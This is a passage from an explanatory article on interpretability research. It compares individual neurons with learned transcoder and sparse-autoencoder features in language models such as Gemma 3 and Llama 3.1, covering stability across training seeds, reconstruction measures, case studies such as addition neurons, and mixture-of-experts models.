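| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 55 | 83 |
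| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26 | 14 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46 | 55 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 34 | 65 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski say that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers, but this depends on the threshold and the layer. With the stricter threshold, the average share over the second half of the layers ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and exceeds half in 7 of them.

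Neuron features make up only 8.9% of the dictionary in the transcoder two thirds of the way up Gemma 3 4B, but they produce 64% of the activations because they are active more than ten times as often as the other features. This helps reconcile the study with that of Ye and colleagues, who counted features instead of activations and found that only 3.2% of a transcoder's decoder vectors matched a neuron's write-out vector at a cosine of 0.9. The share of activations also tends to overstate the importance of neuron features, because being active more often doesn't make a feature more important. A feature for commas, for example, is active far more often than one for "social security".

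The circuit results are better evidence of how important neuron features are. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the circuits from every transcoder but one, for which the share was about 38%. Cutting the Gemma 3 4B circuits from the 100 most influential features per token to the top 10 left the share roughly the same, so neuron features are also common among the most influential features.

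### What comes back with a new random seed

If a dictionary's features reflect something real about a model, training the dictionary again from different random starting weights should give mostly the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as stable if a feature in the other run matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both vectors.

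In a dictionary of 32,768 features, 9,800 were stable, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a dictionary of about a million, 22,000 were stable, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. The dictionary was 32 times larger but had only about 12,000 more stable features. At both sizes, more than 90% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of other features in the small dictionary and 1% in the large one. Two SAEs trained on the same layer's output showed a similar split, with 83% of neuron features and 1.2% of the others recurring.

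Other training methods produce less damning figures. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 features had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 stable ones, so at least four fifths of the stable features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what these other stable features are. Their broader statement that only neuron features are stable therefore fits the TopK dictionaries much better than this transcoder.

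Poor training may also explain part of the instability. In a TopK transcoder, features that didn't match a neuron often kept much of their random starting direction. The median cosine between their encoder vectors before and after training was 0.48, compared with close to zero for features that did match a neuron. Features that stay this close to their random starting directions can't be expected to agree across seeds. The instability is a fair criticism of the dictionaries people use, but longer or better training might find stable features that these runs missed.

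Another experiment suggests that the training objective is a poor guide to which dictionary is right. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors at neuron directions, 92% of the vectors were still at least moderately aligned with a neuron after training (a cosine above 0.5), compared with 11% when they started from random directions. In a comparison with 32 active features per token, starting from neurons raised the transcoder's unexplained variance only from 19.5% to 20.9%. Two very different dictionaries can thus describe a layer almost equally well, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that either dictionary contains the features the model itself uses.

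### Reconstruction and replacement

A substitute for a layer can be good in two senses. It can reproduce the layer's output, or it can leave the model's predictions unchanged. The first is usually measured by the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² / average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average output. The second is measured by the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the probabilities q that the model gives with the substitute in place:

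KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

The two can disagree. In the earlier example with "umbrella" and "sunglasses", the third coordinate of the residual stream had no direct effect on the logits. If a layer's output is (1, −1, 4), a substitute of (1, −1, 0) misses 16 of the 18 units of squared length but still pushes the logits in the right direction. A substitute of (0, 0, 4) misses only 2 of the 18 but removes all of the layer's preference for "umbrella".

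In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons gave poor results on both measures. The FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a matrix to correct the output of the neurons they kept. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the FVU remained much higher than theirs. Further corrections lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. They found the same pattern in the other models they tried, and conclude that transcoders use some of their capacity on structure that does not affect the model's behaviour.

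That may be right, but the comparison favours neurons. The correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which neurons then did better, whereas the transcoders were evaluated without modification. A fairer test would give each transcoder a correction matrix trained the same way. On a third measure, how much of a circuit's influence runs through interpretable units rather than error terms, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons at practical circuit sizes.

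Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to tiny changes in their input. The two sets of responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same using only the neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the other features. Some of this result is expected, because a layer's responses are sums of its neurons' responses and a neuron feature is by definition a close copy of one neuron. Still, if the other features captured real combinations of neurons, including them should have raised the similarity above what the neuron features achieved alone.

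### Addition and line breaks

The 28 neurons that carry out addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B are a useful test because researchers had already worked out what they do. Their activations rise and fall regularly as the numbers increase, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, where a period of 10 corresponds to the last digit. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three dictionaries for features that write to the same small part of the residual stream. They found 87 in the dictionary they studied in most detail. Of these, 63 each closely matched one of the neurons, and their activations over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99 looked much like the neurons'.

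Removing all 87 features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the neurons, so the dictionary's features largely duplicated the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 features that did not closely match neurons as artefacts of training, because removing those alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 close matches left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing the 24 as well lowered it by about another 45 points. This suggests that the 24 can partly compensate for the loss of the others, which is hard to reconcile with calling them artefacts.

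The second case concerns line breaks. In text with lines of fixed width, some features are most active at a certain distance from the start of the line, which helps a model predict where the line will end. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features of this type followed the activations of a single neuron. But a looser search over all layers found 142 candidates, of which only 27 were neuron features. The layer 20 examples are therefore less typical than they would seem on their own.

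### Where learned features do better

Transcoders succeed most clearly on common word pairs, such as "social security". In the probing test, the best transcoder feature's top example contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron's top example practically never did. A large dictionary should help most with such pairs because a language has far more of them than a layer has neurons.

The advantage depends on how the dictionary was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder reached only 2.6%, while a version trained so that smaller portions of the dictionary also had to work on their own reached 21.7%. But for broader concepts, neurons did better than learned features in every model when Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the single most informative unit for each of 113 tasks, which included sentiment, code and toxicity. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks and the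 transcoder on 18, with 25 ties.

The case for transcoders is also stronger in early layers, where neuron features never made up more than a third of a circuit. This may be because early neurons are more polysemantic, so copying them would be a poor way to build a sparse dictionary. In the sorting test, transcoder features also remained easier to tell apart than neurons when the examples came from the whole activation range.

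The prompt about the colour red shows how a learned feature can separate meanings that neurons mix. Gemma 3 4B has to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, three relevant neurons are active on that word:

| Neuron | Other things that activate it | Activation on the Russian word |
|---|---|---|
| 5039 | "transparent", "display", "redirect" | 5.3 |
| 7405 | Other colours and the word "color" | 8.0 |
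| 10102 | Similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy" | 1.4 |

The three neurons have red in common, but none of them is a "red" neuron. Suppose that "transparent" gives the first neuron an activation of 6, "blue" gives the second 8, and "teddy" gives the third 6, with the other two inactive each time. A unit that added the three activations and subtracted 10 would be inactive on all of those words but have an activation of 4.7 on the Russian word for red. A transcoder doesn't take the neurons' activations as input, but an encoder vector that blends their read-in directions can work in much the same way.

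One TopK transcoder had two features of roughly this kind, whose strongest examples were all the word "red". The decoder vector of one was about 0.68 times the write-out vector of neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times that of neuron 7405, with small contributions from two other neurons. The combination of all four had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Advocates of dictionaries hoped for this kind of result, but it comes from one prompt, and the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer did not reproduce it. The closest feature in that transcoder was a copy of neuron 5039, with the same mixture of "red" and "transparent".

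### Faults of learned features

A dictionary of learned features never captures a model's activations completely. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their small model's activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model lost 21% of the benefit of its feed-forward layer. With 131,072 features, it lost 5.5%. Keeping every neuron avoids this loss, but a circuit of 200 neurons is also incomplete.

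The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the smallest one, with 512 features, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, there were three for base64. One preferred letters, one preferred digits, and the third responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, researchers can count the base64 features in a given dictionary but not in the model itself. Splitting can be useful, since it revealed the third feature, which the researchers had not thought to look for. But two researchers with different dictionaries can divide the same circuit into different numbers of parts.

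Learned features don't solve the problem of labels either. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) point out that a label based on top-activating text doesn't describe what would change if the feature were removed. Huang and colleagues made the same criticism about neurons. Liu and Deng projected each feature's decoder vector through the output matrix and checked whether the ten tokens it promotes most belong together. About a quarter of features passed in Gemma 2, while in Llama 3.1 8B the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but in 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature that passed affected its top token more than removing a comparable feature that failed. Many of the features that failed presumably act through later layers, as many neurons do.

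### Choosing a unit

Neurons are a better starting point than learned features for tracing a behaviour through the later layers of a model. They need no extra training, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about three hours on a high-end processor to train a transcoder for one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model. Neurons are also part of the model, so changing one changes the real computation. Researchers can follow them through training without training a new dictionary for every saved version of the model.

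Learned features are better than neurons for finding narrow concepts that no single neuron represents, studying early layers, and writing descriptions that need to hold at moderate as well as strong activations. They are also a good second step when a neuron in a circuit has several meanings, because a researcher can look for features that are active on only some of the neuron's examples, as with "red".

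Two checks would prevent most of the misunderstandings. The first is to compare an interesting feature with its nearest neuron. If they match, the neuron's existing description and connections apply, and the dictionary has added little. The second is to look for the feature in a dictionary trained from another seed. A feature that matches no neuron and doesn't appear in the second dictionary may still predict text well, but there is little reason to treat it as part of the model until an intervention shows that it affects the model's behavior.

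### Larger models and mixtures of experts

The comparisons by Shabalin and Piotrowski cover dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text and before any training as assistants. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neuron features in the dictionary rises steadily with model size, from 3.6% to 17.7% in the second half of the layers. This may be because larger models have more neurons to copy, rather than necessarily because their neurons are cleaner. The number of neurons per layer grew from 6,912 to 21,504, while the dictionaries all had 262,144 features.

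Mixture-of-experts models divide each feed-forward layer into many small networks, or experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. Counting both signs, that is slightly more than the number of features in a typical transcoder, so a perfect dictionary of that size could only copy neurons. In a real one, only 26% of the neurons had a matching feature, or 44% when training started from neuron directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend using at least four times as many features as neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models.

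The lack of a matching learned feature isn't evidence that a neuron is unimportant. Even a layer with the same design and number of neurons as a Gemma 3 4B layer, trained to imitate it, recovered only 73% of the original's neurons.

Having so many neurons may make each one more specific. When the search covered the selectable experts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron for a word pair had that pair in its top example 20% of the time, far more often than in any dense model in the study. In circuits for 23 short prompts, one or two experts carried more than half of the influence that passed through the selectable experts in a layer. But an additional expert, which is active on every token, often carried more influence than all the selectable experts combined, and the neurons in experts of this kind seem to be largely polysemantic. These results are preliminary, but they matter because most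 of the leading open models are now mixtures of experts.
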